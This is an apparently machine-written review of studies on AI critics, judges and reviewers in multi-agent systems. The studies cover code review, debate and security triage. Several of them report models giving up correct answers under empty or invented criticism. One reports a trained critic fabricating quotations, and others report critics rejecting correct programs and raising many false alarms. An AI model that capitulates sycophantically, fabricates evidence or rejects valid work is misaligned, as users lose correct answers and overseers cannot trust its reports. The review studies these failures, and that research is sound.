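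Changing the judge's sycophancy level made little difference. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy stayed at about 86% to 87% whether the judge was strict or sycophantic. One likely reason is that a judge can't agree with both agents when they disagree with each other. At level 8, the judge was told to agree with the agents but not which one to side with, so it still needed another reason to choose one.

### Authors who give in to false criticism

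An agent that objects more often will also object to more correct answers, so the result depends on how the author responds. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, tested authors with critics that were wrong on purpose. A "hypercritical" critic rejected every answer, and a "malicious" one attacked only the correct answers. The researchers told the authors to weigh the criticism and change an answer only when justified.

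The simplest critic picked a stock phrase saying that the answer looked wrong, and gave no reasons. This alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 96.5% to 76.0%. When the critic also invented studies and statistics, accuracy fell to 54.6%.

A critic that rejects everything will sometimes be right, and GPT-4o corrected 58% of its wrong answers after receiving the invented evidence. Only 3.5% of its answers were wrong to begin with, so these corrections added just 2 points. The results with the malicious critic imply that GPT-4o also gave up about 44 points' worth of right answers, or more than 20 for each one it gained.

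More generally, let a be the share of answers that are right at first, d the share of these that the author gives up, and r the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Criticising everything raises accuracy only if

(1 − a)r > ad, or a < r/(r + d).

For GPT-4o on ARC-Challenge, r is about 0.58 and d about 0.45, so the critic would raise accuracy only if the author started below 56%. The critic doesn't necessarily help on harder questions, because r falls along with the author's initial accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, the same critic lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 44.1% to 33.9%.

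Indiscriminate criticism did help in one case on those questions, when the small model Gemma 3 12B improved from 32.6% to 36.7% with a critic that used a more conversational style. But an author that replaced a wrong answer with a random choice from the other three options would be right a third of the time, so the criticism may have contained nothing useful.

Models that reason at length before answering held up much better. On ARC-Challenge, o4-mini fell from 97.6% to 95.4% when the critic invented studies, and lost about 5 points when the critic gave no reasons. Its answers were also fairly stable over four rounds of criticism, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B often switched from the right answer to a wrong one and back.

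The hardest test, the benchmark WAFER-QA, used real evidence. Ming and colleagues had a web-searching agent look for support for a wrong answer to each question, and kept only the 1,282 questions for which three searches in a row found some. When critics quoted this evidence, accuracy fell by more than half for most of the stronger models, with o4-mini again the exception.

Changing an answer because of a web page is not clearly sycophancy, though. One question asks which product can use petroleum as a raw material, and the expected answer is plastic soda bottles. The critic cites evidence that aluminium smelters use a material made from crude oil, which is a fair reason to hesitate before rejecting aluminium cans. Ming and colleagues kept only questions with evidence for a second answer, so many of them are probably ambiguous. An author's best response might be to point out the ambiguity,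 but even when allowed to, no model did so in more than 27% of cases.

Giving up a right answer because of a stock phrase is much closer to sycophancy, because the phrase contains no evidence.

### The same criticism in a sterner voice

In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) tested whether a critic's tone matters. Five models judged claims about cause and effect, and a critic then questioned their reasoning without knowing the right answer. The critiques differed only in their opening, which was either polite and collaborative or stern and commanding.

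| Tone | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Net gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 100 of 518 (19.3%) | 154 of 612 (25.2%) | 54 |
| Stern | 149 of 518 (28.8%) | 188 of 612 (30.7%) | 39 |

The stern critic changed more answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and improved accuracy less overall. Both critics improved accuracy partly because more than half of the answers were wrong at first. If 90% had been right, either critic would have lowered accuracy by changing right and wrong answers at the same rates.

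The models reacted differently to a stern critic. GPT-3.5 gave up right answers 14.8 points more often and corrected no more of its errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up 8.2 points more of its right answers but corrected 9.2 points more of its wrong ones. Tone made almost no difference to GPT-4o.

In mathematics, Chang and Geng found the opposite. When they gave models a wrong hint with each problem, firm criticism helped more than polite criticism. Claude's accuracy was 95.4% before criticism, 94.4% after polite criticism and 98.0% after firm criticism. But the paper's examples suggest that tone was not the only reason, because the critics also treated the hints differently. In one, Claude had correctly worked out that a house purchase was $9,500 over budget. The polite critic asked whether the hint of $11,403 meant that Claude had missed a fee, and Claude invented one. In another, the firm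 critic told a model to check its answer without giving priority to outside hints.

The results also depend on which model scores the answers. Criticism appeared to help four of the five models with causal questions when GPT-4o scored the responses, but only one when GPT-5.2 scored the same responses. The table above uses GPT-4o's scores, so its small net gains might disappear with a different scorer.

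### Review by colleagues or one agent in charge

Agents can also approve bad work for reasons other than sycophancy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight coders all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflict, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would already cost $1,445 per patient.

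The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. With Mythos Preview, the team scored 59 points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 points with Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several kinds of review. Coders needed approval from a dedicated reviewer, one another or the manager before finishing their part. In another version, the reviewers also had to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

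Putting one coder in charge of safety worked better on this task. This safety lead had to make sure the finished program met the safety goal, and could change any file to do so. The gains over the ordinary team, averaged across the five models, were as follows.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Safety lead | +26.4 points | +1.5 points |
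| Written safety specification | +15.2 points | +5.3 points |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 points | +8.5 points |
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |

The second task was to write a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. Here the safety lead alone made no significant difference, and even with both the lead and the written specification, the team did not match a single agent. The evidence for naming one responsible agent therefore comes mainly from the sepsis task and from a third set of tasks, in which teams wrote consulting proposals. In those tasks, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of Opus 4.1 teams above that of a single agent.

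Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases and tried to fix it. In the ordinary teams, an agent noticed the missed cases in only about 27% of runs. Statistically, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The researchers observed the behaviours but did not assign them, so this does not prove cause, and on the recommender task the figure was only 16%.

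Telling these agents to be more disagreeable might not have helped much. A coder that has never run the whole program doesn't know that it misses patients, so it has nothing to object to. The safety lead had a reason to look and the authority to act on what it found.

The study had no adversarial roles, so it doesn't show how a reviewer rewarded for finding safety problems would have performed. Its safety score also measures a choice between two goals as much as skill, since a program that treated every patient would score 100%.

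### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

People have assigned disagreement since at least 1587, when the Catholic Church introduced the devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. Companies later gave a committee member the same role. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on people playing this role.

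In the first experiment, participants used a computer to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each seemed to be in a group of four, but the other members' messages were scripted. In some groups, one member argued for much higher compensation than everyone else wanted. Some participants believed this was the member's own opinion and others believed the experimenter had asked for it, but the arguments were identical. Participants who thought the dissenter was sincere considered both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for their original view.

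The second experiment, which Nemeth and two colleagues published in 2001, asked participants for solutions to a management problem. It included a devil's advocate who argued a position everybody knew she believed. Even she had no significant effect on the number or quality of the solutions, whereas a dissenter who used the same words without being assigned the role increased both. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they know they can't change that person's mind.

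These experiments measured what individuals thought, not whether a group made the right decision. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) points out this difference and cites earlier reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also report that past research found devil's advocacy better than methods without conflict. So an assigned critic can be better than no critic, even if it is worse than one who really disagrees.

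In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, reported in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), real differences of opinion also did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups became less likely to keep investing in a failing option when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

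Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured how much better groups decide when their members really disagree. Groups of three had to choose the best of four job candidates, but each member received only part of the information, which was misleading on its own. When all three members began with the same wrong favourite, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the right candidate. When they began with different favourites, all of them wrong, 12 of 46 (26%) did. When they began with different favourites and one member favoured the right candidate, 26 of 42 (62%) did.

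Disagreement therefore helped even when nobody was right at first. Groups that disagreed talked longer than groups that agreed (about 26 minutes versus 15) and mentioned more of the available information (71% versus 54%).

This mechanism carries over to AI agents only if the agents have different information. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, all the agents had the same question and no private information, so longer discussion could bring out few new facts. Using different models is one way to get real disagreement, but the benefit was small and inconsistent. On MMLU Pro without a judge, two Qwen agents and one Llama agent scored 73.0%, and three Qwen agents scored 72.1%. In pairs, replacing one Qwen agent with a Llama agent lowered accuracy.

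Nemeth's finding about role-players may not carry over to AI agents. Her participants knew who was playing devil's advocate, but Yao's agents received only one another's answers, not the prompts behind them, so a designer can keep the role secret. Models may also tend to make the opposite error. Nemeth's participants held more firmly to their views when they faced an assigned critic, while GPT-4o gave up right answers to a critic that offered no argument. A human group may need a critic it takes more seriously, while a group of models may need authors that are less easily swayed.

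### Less agreement, less sycophancy or more accuracy

A prompt can make agents agree less simply by forbidding them to concede. To show that the agents have become less sycophantic, a researcher would also have to vary the quality of the objections. A less sycophantic agent gives up fewer right answers when an objection is empty but still corrects its errors when the objection is good. An agent that ignores all criticism keeps its right answers but also keeps its errors. None of these experiments with AI agents tests both kinds of objection in a group with an assigned dissenter.

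Higher accuracy also requires at least one agent in the group to have the right answer or be able to find it. The results so far support telling agents not to agree for the sake of agreement, but they give little reason to expect a large gain from it. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen and Llama paired as two troublemakers reached 82.06% accuracy, while Qwen alone reached 85.50%.

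## Adversarial Review: a second agent that challenges the code reviewer

If authors give up right answers because of bad criticism, one remedy is to check the criticism before the author sees it. DeepSeek trained a second model to check its proof checker's criticism. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) uses only prompts. One agent writes code, a second reviews it, and a third challenges the review before anything is edited. Qiu and Gill call only the third agent the "critic".

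*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) hypothesises that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the work itself. If a reviewer claims that a program crashes when n is zero, the critic only has to check that one claim. But Qiu and Gill's critic has to pick out any flags that aren't real bugs and also name any real bugs the reviewer missed. The second task is about as hard as reviewing the code from scratch.

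Despite the method's name, the critic is closer to a sceptical colleague than to an adversarial evaluator. It gets no reward for defeating the reviewer and can agree with it at any point.

### Two loops and a stopping rule

The author first writes a version of the code, which doesn't change during the inner loop. In that loop, the reviewer lists flaws and ends with a verdict of "approve" or "needs changes", and the critic agrees or disagrees with the review. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer writes a new review for the critic to judge. The loop ends when they agree or after five rounds.

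In the outer loop, the author edits the code to address the agreed review, and the inner loop starts again on the new version. The process stops only when the reviewer finds no flaws on its first pass and the critic immediately agrees. If the critic objects and the reviewer persuades it to agree, the author must still produce another version, even if the final review lists nothing to fix.

This rule lets fewer buggy programs pass, but it also sends back more correct ones. Suppose the reviewer and the critic each miss half of all bugs and each raise a false objection to 20% of correct programs. If their mistakes were independent, 25% of buggy programs and 64% of correct ones would pass the first time. In practice, the two agents are copies of one model, so they probably miss many of the same bugs.

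### Results on programming tasks

Qiu and Gill tested the method on 105 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, 57 of them labelled hard. They compared it with simpler kinds of review and with MARS, a panel in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their comments for the author. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | Agents | All 105 problems | 57 hard problems |
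|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 solved |
| Author reviews its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 solved |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 solved |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 solved |
| MARS panel | 5 | 82% | 39 solved |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 solved |

One or two ordinary reviewers made no visible difference. Adversarial Review solved about ten more problems than a single reviewer, most of them hard, but only five more than the panel. Even if it had solved every problem the panel solved and five more, two equally good methods would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time.

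The methods also differ in how many times the author could revise its code. With one or two reviewers, it revised once. The panel allowed two rounds of revision, and Adversarial Review continued until its stopping rule was satisfied. Qiu and Gill write that removing the critic turns their method into the single-reviewer one, but the reviewer could still send the code back repeatedly. They didn't test that arrangement, so some of the gain may come from the extra revisions.

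Their results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects, are similarly difficult to interpret. Adversarial Review fixed 75.2% of the problems, compared with 72.6% for the panel and 71.6% for an agent without review. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the agent without review. It also had to write a plan and have it reviewed before changing any code, which the other two methods did not require. Planning may therefore explain part of the gain.

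The critic's challenge led to the only fix that passed the tests for a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, where clearing a chart also wiped out the settings that hide some of its labels. The other two methods restored the settings afterwards, and their fixes failed. The reviewer in Adversarial Review at first made the same mistake, but the critic caught it, and the author changed the code that was wiping out the settings.

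In the astronomy library Astropy, the task was to add one option to a function that writes tables. The reviewer raised the case of a user calling the reading function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The author wrote a new reading function and removed a stable setting, and its code failed the tests. The agent without review made a smaller change that passed.

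### A lower score on real code changes

A speculative flag often does little harm when the goal is working code, because the author can ignore a weak objection or handle an unlikely input without breaking the program. It does more harm when the review itself is the product. To measure this, Qiu and Gill ran the inner loop alone on 100 changes that people had proposed to real software projects. The changes came from *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark built from human reviewers' comments. GPT-5.2 decided which of the agents' comments matched the human ones, and the score was F1, the combination of precision and recall used in the debate experiments.

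Adversarial Review had the lowest F1 score, at 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer, 0.501 for the panel and 0.503 for two reviewers. Qiu and Gill studied two of the failures in detail.

In the first, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three hedged concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug. A final formatting step turned every concern into a separate comment, and GPT-5.2 judged three of the five comments to be fabricated. The F1 on this change was 0.25.

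The cost of the extra comments is easy to see if F1 is written as

F1 = 2 × matched comments / (agents' comments + human comments).

The critic was supposed to remove spurious flags, but here it made the list longer. If one of the five comments matches one of the three that people made, F1 is 2/8, or 0.25. Reporting only the real bug would have given 2/4, or 0.50.

In the second failure, the reviewer approved the change and the critic pointed out a bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, and the critic gave in. The final review omitted the bug and had an F1 score of 0.286. The panel, whose reviewers never argue with one another, caught the bug and scored 0.667.

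Qiu and Gill call both failures false consensus. The second is the same collapse of disagreement seen in groups of agents, and the inner loop makes it more likely because the loop normally ends when the agents agree. I think the first differs only in timing, since the critic agreed before any argument began.

### Disagreement that must cite evidence

Qiu and Gill repaired the method by changing only the prompts. The critic now has three possible verdicts instead of two:

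- It agrees, and the reviewer keeps every flag unchanged.
- It disagrees and cites code that contradicts a flag. The reviewer then revises or drops the flag.
- It doubts a flag but has no contradicting code. The reviewer must cite code that confirms the bug and keep the flag, or cite code that refutes it and drop the flag.

When a critic challenges the reviewer, neither agent can settle a question by sounding confident. Suppose a one-line function should return n separate lists, and it returns `[[]] * n`. If the reviewer claims that the function crashes when n is zero, the critic can cite the line itself, because Python returns an empty list in that case. If the reviewer objects that all n entries are the same list, the critic might doubt that this matters in the program. The reviewer would then have to find a place where the program changes one of the lists.

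The new version scored 0.533, the highest of the five. But Qiu and Gill had studied failures on this benchmark, rewritten the prompts to prevent them, and tested the result on the same 100 changes. They did not revise the competing methods in this way. Kumar's full collection has 350 changes, so they could have tested the new version on the other 250. The lead over two reviewers is also only 0.03, and Qiu and Gill give no margin of error.

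It isn't clear that the demand for evidence produced the improvement, either. The new prompt also requires the reviewer to adopt any missed bug that the critic names, whatever the verdict. That instruction alone would have kept the bug in the second failure, and it doesn't require the critic to cite anything. It could make the first failure worse, because the reviewer would have to adopt the critic's speculative bug too. The first failure improves only if the critic starts to challenge hedged flags, as the new prompt encourages it to do. Qiu and Gill changed all these instructions together, so their experiment can't separate the effects.

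The prompts also don't guarantee that a citation is genuine. In the debate experiments at Google DeepMind, a trained critic learned to invent quotations from the author's solution. Software could easily check whether a cited line exists, but not whether it supports the argument.

Qiu and Gill have not rerun the other tests with the repaired version. Their SWE-bench Verified test used the original two-verdict version, so it remains unknown whether better reviews would also have led to better fixes.

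### Human comments as an answer key

A high F1 on this benchmark means that the agents' comments resemble those of human reviewers. If an agent finds a real bug that no human reviewer mentioned, its comment gets no match. Kumar acknowledges that human reviews are not exhaustive and uses a separate label, "plausible", for comments that are factually correct but have no human counterpart. Qiu and Gill also warn that the benchmark may penalise valid comments.

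The judge is another source of error. Kumar checked 30 of its decisions against the written rules and found substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). When a second model judged 127 comments, it agreed with the first on 78.7%. Experts also often disagree on such questions. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 review comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and pairs of them gave the same label between 48% and 75% of the time.

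The scores are hard to compare across studies, too. The eight models Kumar tested each found at most about 31% of the issues people had raised. At that recall, F1 can't exceed 0.48 even if every comment is right, yet Qiu and Gill's single reviewer scored 0.495. Either Claude Sonnet 4.5 found considerably more issues than Kumar's models did, or the two studies counted matches differently.

### Adding and removing the second check

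*Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (Wang, 2026) provides a cleaner test of a checker of other agents' reports. Three agents running on DeepSeek-V3 examined 262 short functions. About half had a security flaw, and the rest were repaired versions of the same kind of code. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read the code and all three reports, looking for contradictions and unsupported claims.

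Without the checker, the three agents flagged all 132 faulty functions but also 119 of the 130 safe ones. With it, the system still flagged every faulty function, but false alarms fell to 78, raising precision from 52.6% to 62.9%. The checker must have been able to distinguish some false alarms from real flaws, because dropping flags at random would have removed some correct ones too.

The result is far from a usable review, since 60% of the safe functions still had false alarms. The functions also came from a synthetic test collection, where flaws are simpler than in real software. Because the checker came from a different model family, the experiment doesn't show whether another copy of DeepSeek-V3 would have done as well.

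### Refute-or-Promote

False alarms are a particular problem in security because maintainers have to investigate every plausible report. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a system that tries to disprove each suspected flaw before anyone reports it. Its agents are instructed to be more hostile than Qiu and Gill's critic, but in both systems the role is set only by a prompt.

In the first stage, one agent argues that the flaw is real and two argue that it isn't. The opponents see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning, so that they don't adopt it. The claim survives only if the advocate makes a plausible case and neither opponent can refute the claim from the code. The second stage repeats this with two advocates and three opponents, some of whom get more background than others. A practical test of the claim follows, then a critique by a model from a different family.

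Over 31 days and seven projects, the system rejected about 135 of roughly 171 suspected flaws, or 79%. In the two projects where Agarwal used the settled version of the procedure, it rejected 25 of 30 (83%). The work led to four entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, eight accepted security-related fixes without an entry, and corrections to the C++ standard, among other results.

Acceptance by a project's maintainers is better evidence than a match with a human comment, but it covers only the reports that survived. The rejection rate doesn't show how many real flaws the system threw away. If 40 of the 171 suspected flaws had been real, a perfect filter that rejected 135 would have kept 36 real flaws, while a random filter that rejected as many would have kept about eight.

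Agarwal did not measure recall, but the agents unanimously rejected at least one real flaw, in the colour-management library lcms2. Agarwal overrode them after an agent with a different assignment strengthened the case for it, and the flaw became one of the four catalogue entries.

The agents were also unanimous about a flaw that did not exist. In an early campaign on the encryption library OpenSSL, ten dedicated reviewers endorsed the same claim, and a single test then disproved it. Agarwal made practical tests mandatory as a result. (In June 2026 OpenSSL (2026) confirmed a low-severity flaw of the same general kind in the same part of the library, reported by someone else. Its advisory doesn't connect the two.)

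The last stage uses a different model family because copies of one model can easily share a mistake. That stage rejected about five claims that had passed the earlier stages. In one project, it also found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that agents from the first family had approved.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the idea more directly with 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the programs and documents caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it differed from the first model, because it was a better reviewer, or both.

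Agarwal's results don't show which parts of Refute-or-Promote matter, because no experiment removed one stage at a time. Agarwal ran every campaign alone, with expert knowledge of the field, and kept changing the procedure as failures appeared. Human judgment was still needed to choose targets and overrule bad rejections. Results also depended on the target. About 15 agents found two catalogued flaws in the file-system library libfuse, while more than 80 found none in Chrome.

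The dates are another reason to doubt the comparison between the early and later versions. Agarwal credits the catalogued OpenSSL flaw to a second campaign that began on 29 March, after practical tests had become mandatory. According to OpenSSL's advisory, which rates the flaw as moderate, Agarwal reported it on 18 March, before that campaign began.

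## Strict critics, lenient critics and no critic: controlled comparisons

Unlike Adversarial Review and Refute-or-Promote, some experiments change only the critic's instructions and keep the model and the work the same, which shows how the instructions affect the critic. Others remove the critic and measure the effect.

### One validator, two instructions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined notes that three commercial AI products had written from 142 medical consultations. A model listed possible errors in the notes, and a validator compared each note with the consultation transcript to decide whether the claimed errors were real. For 1,295 of these claims, Fox and colleagues tried two instructions on the same validator, Claude Opus 5. The strict instruction was to refute a claim if refuting it was at all defensible. The lenient instruction was to keep a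 claim if a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected, even if it was minor.

The validator upheld 9.3% of the claims under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Switching from strict to lenient changed its verdict on 902 claims, always from refuted to upheld. Changing the model had a much smaller effect, with GPT-5.5 upholding 17.8% under the strict instruction.

The strict validator rejected more of the claimed errors than the lenient one, so it found at least one error in only 27.8% of the notes, compared with 96.5%. Neither figure is the true error rate. Two clinicians agreed with 32 of 33 errors that had survived the full strict procedure, which added a second model and a tie-breaker. But they also judged all 13 of the refuted claims they saw to be real errors. Those 13 came from claims that the validators had rated important, so they don't show how often the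 strict procedure was wrong overall, but they do suggest that it achieved its precision by discarding real errors.

A harsher tone can also lower scores without making them more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a small test at the University of Idaho, Overton added three lines to a judge's prompt telling it to be harsh but fair. Explanations by four models had average coherence scores between 4.84 and 4.89 out of 5 before the change, and between 3.63 and 4.50 after it. The lowest score went to explanations by the judge's own model. Nobody had established the correct scores, so the test measures only severity.

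### Tone, stakes and specific checks

Instructions can also tell a critic what is at stake. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) describes prompts for finding security flaws in code, some stressing the benefit of keeping development moving and others the danger of a breach. Mentioning the benefit made the models miss more flaws, while mentioning the danger hardly changed their verdicts. One explanation is that a request to find security flaws already implies the danger of a breach, whereas speed is a new reason to approve the code.

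This asymmetry reversed with a second pair of prompts, which reworded the task instead of the consequences. But critics never found more flaws with the positive wording than with the negative one, for any model or category of flaw.

Telling the critic to perform a particular check may work better than telling it to be tough. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed papers containing 145 planted errors and found only a small fraction of them by default. A one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled detection. Among judges of computer-using agents, two thirds of errors came from accepting an unfinished task. *OSReward* similarly suggests telling these judges explicitly to check completion, but this is still untested.

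Instructions matter less when the critic has an answer key. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave small models six roles, including a strict judge and a lenient one, and had them grade answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The accuracy of the best judges varied by at most 0.55 points across roles. These judges saw the correct answer next to the student's, so they had little to judge strictly or leniently, whereas the medical validators had to decide what counted as an error.

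### When a review must include a repair

A critic can become stricter without being told to be. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. They varied only what the answer had to contain: a verdict, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict followed by an explanation and a repair if the model rejected the program.

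On one benchmark, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 43 of 164 correct programs and accepted 4 of 164 buggy ones when it gave only a verdict. When it also had to give an explanation and a repair, it rejected 120 correct programs and accepted no buggy ones. It therefore caught four more buggy programs but raised 77 more false alarms.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 reasons that the models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of them, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would prove it. In another 14%, the model rejected the program for breaking an unstated requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

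The size of this effect depends heavily on the models and on the answer key. The replication described in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* used six newer models and found serious errors in the original data. In one of the three benchmarks, the testing code never ran its own checks, so any program that loaded counted as correct. The table shows how the results changed.

| Experiment | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | Correct programs rejected: with explanation and repair | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only | Buggy programs accepted: with explanation and repair |
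|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Newer models, labels corrected by hand-checked cases | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The effect kept its direction but shrank from an increase of 18.8 points to one of 2.2. In many of the supposed false alarms, the critic had rightly rejected a program that the answer key wrongly labelled correct. One round of checks found 39 more faulty programs among those labelled correct, and in 29 cases a reviewer had already rejected the program and named the fault. The last row may slightly understate false alarms, because these checks concentrated on programs that reviewers had rejected.

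For a developer, the longer review may be worth a few more false alarms. When the newer models correctly rejected a buggy program, their repair passed the tests 93.1% of the time. But of 121 repairs to programs that still counted as correct after the later checks, 35 failed the tests or didn't run.

Letting the reviewer run code did not clearly solve this problem. In a small additional test, a coding agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it ran only its own rewritten version, so it did not test whether the original program had the fault it claimed.

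### The same answers with and without a reviewer

To find out whether a reviewer helps, a researcher needs to know how well the model would have done without one. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answer 100 olympiad mathematics problems once. Each of three reviewers then saw the same answers, and Gemini could revise an answer once if the reviewer rejected it.

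| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| The author's own model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The author's own model caught the most errors, but gpt-oss-20b led to more repairs. Only the gain of 12 from gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant, and the difference between 58 and 64 is not. Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, changed no final answers but doubled token use.

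Self-review did so little damage mainly because the author usually ignored the false rejections. It kept its answer after 15 of the 18 and changed the other three right answers to wrong ones. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, it would have finished with 43 right answers, fewer than without a review.

The comparison slightly favors gpt-oss-20b. Tanveer could not read 16% of its reviews and counted them as approvals, which may have hidden some false rejections as well as some correct ones. The three reviewers received only the last 2,000 characters of each solution.

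### Correct criticism that the author ignores

A model that ignores false criticism of its work may ignore correct criticism too. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organising agents that all ran on gpt-oss-120b. In one, a planner divided up a problem, a solver answered it and a reviewer sent comments to the solver, which did not have to change its answer. In the other, three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. The agents worked on 4,181 competition mathematics problems and could try again if an outside evaluator rejected the answer they submitted.

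| Measure | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of repairs guided by the reviewer | 0.051 | 0.286 |
| Right answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

A single agent that could also try again solved 78.8% of the problems, so both arrangements improved on having no reviewer. But the system with a separate reviewer used about 8 times as many tokens as the single agent, and the shared discussion used about 13 times as many.

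Precision measures how often a critic's warnings are right. For a warning to help, the author also has to change the answer, and the new answer has to be correct. Suppose a critic correctly flags 30 wrong answers and raises 5 false alarms, for a precision of 86%. If the author changes a third of the 30 and gets half of those right, the critic produces five repairs. Perfect precision would remove the false alarms but add no repairs, while there would be five more repairs if the author acted on two thirds of the correct warnings.

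The rules explain part of the difference in uptake. In the shared discussion, a single objection stops the group from submitting an answer, so the agents must change the answer or persuade the objector. A solver with a separate reviewer can ignore an objection, which also helps it keep correct answers when the reviewer objects wrongly.

Yang and colleagues tried to make the solver more attentive by requiring it to acknowledge each criticism explicitly. It then changed its answer after only 17.5% of useful criticisms, and the share of problems solved fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. Apparently the solver could follow the instruction without changing its answer.

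Putting the criticism directly into the solver's working text raised the share of problems solved to 86.3%. Yet the solver acted on only 22.7% of useful criticism, less than in the original system, so greater uptake alone can't explain the improvement. In a smaller test with Gemma 3 models, uptake of the separate reviewer's criticism was again much lower (9.2% compared with 74.2%), but the ranking of the systems changed. An author can clearly make a precise critic useless by ignoring it, but the experiments don't establish how much this reduces accuracy.

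### Criticism of work that is already right

Getting authors to accept more criticism is risky when most of their work is right, because they have few errors to fix and many right answers they could change to wrong ones. GPT-4o's answers to school science questions, for example, were mostly right.

Snorkel AI's *The self-critique paradox* (2025) reports a small in-house experiment that fits this pattern. Two models criticised and revised their own answers to 50 visual reasoning tasks over five rounds. On tasks where Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with high accuracy, its average fell from 98.1% to 56.9%, with eight tasks getting worse and none better. On tasks where it began at 0%, accuracy rose to 60%. That increase came from three tasks, which implies the group had only five.

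The test exaggerates the contrast because Snorkel AI grouped the tasks by their first scores. Chance alone would have raised the group that started at 0% and lowered the one that started at 98.1%, because scores that extreme have almost no room to move the other way. The second model, o4-mini, showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Its score fell from 94.2% to 78.4% on its easy tasks and rose from 0% to 20% on its hard ones.

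False criticism can lead an agent to damage a working system as well as an answer. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this on 365 tasks. Each agent started with correct work, which it had either just finished or taken over from an earlier session, and then received a message blaming that work for a later problem. The agent could find evidence supporting the work but could not access the facts that would disprove the accusation. The best response was therefore to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

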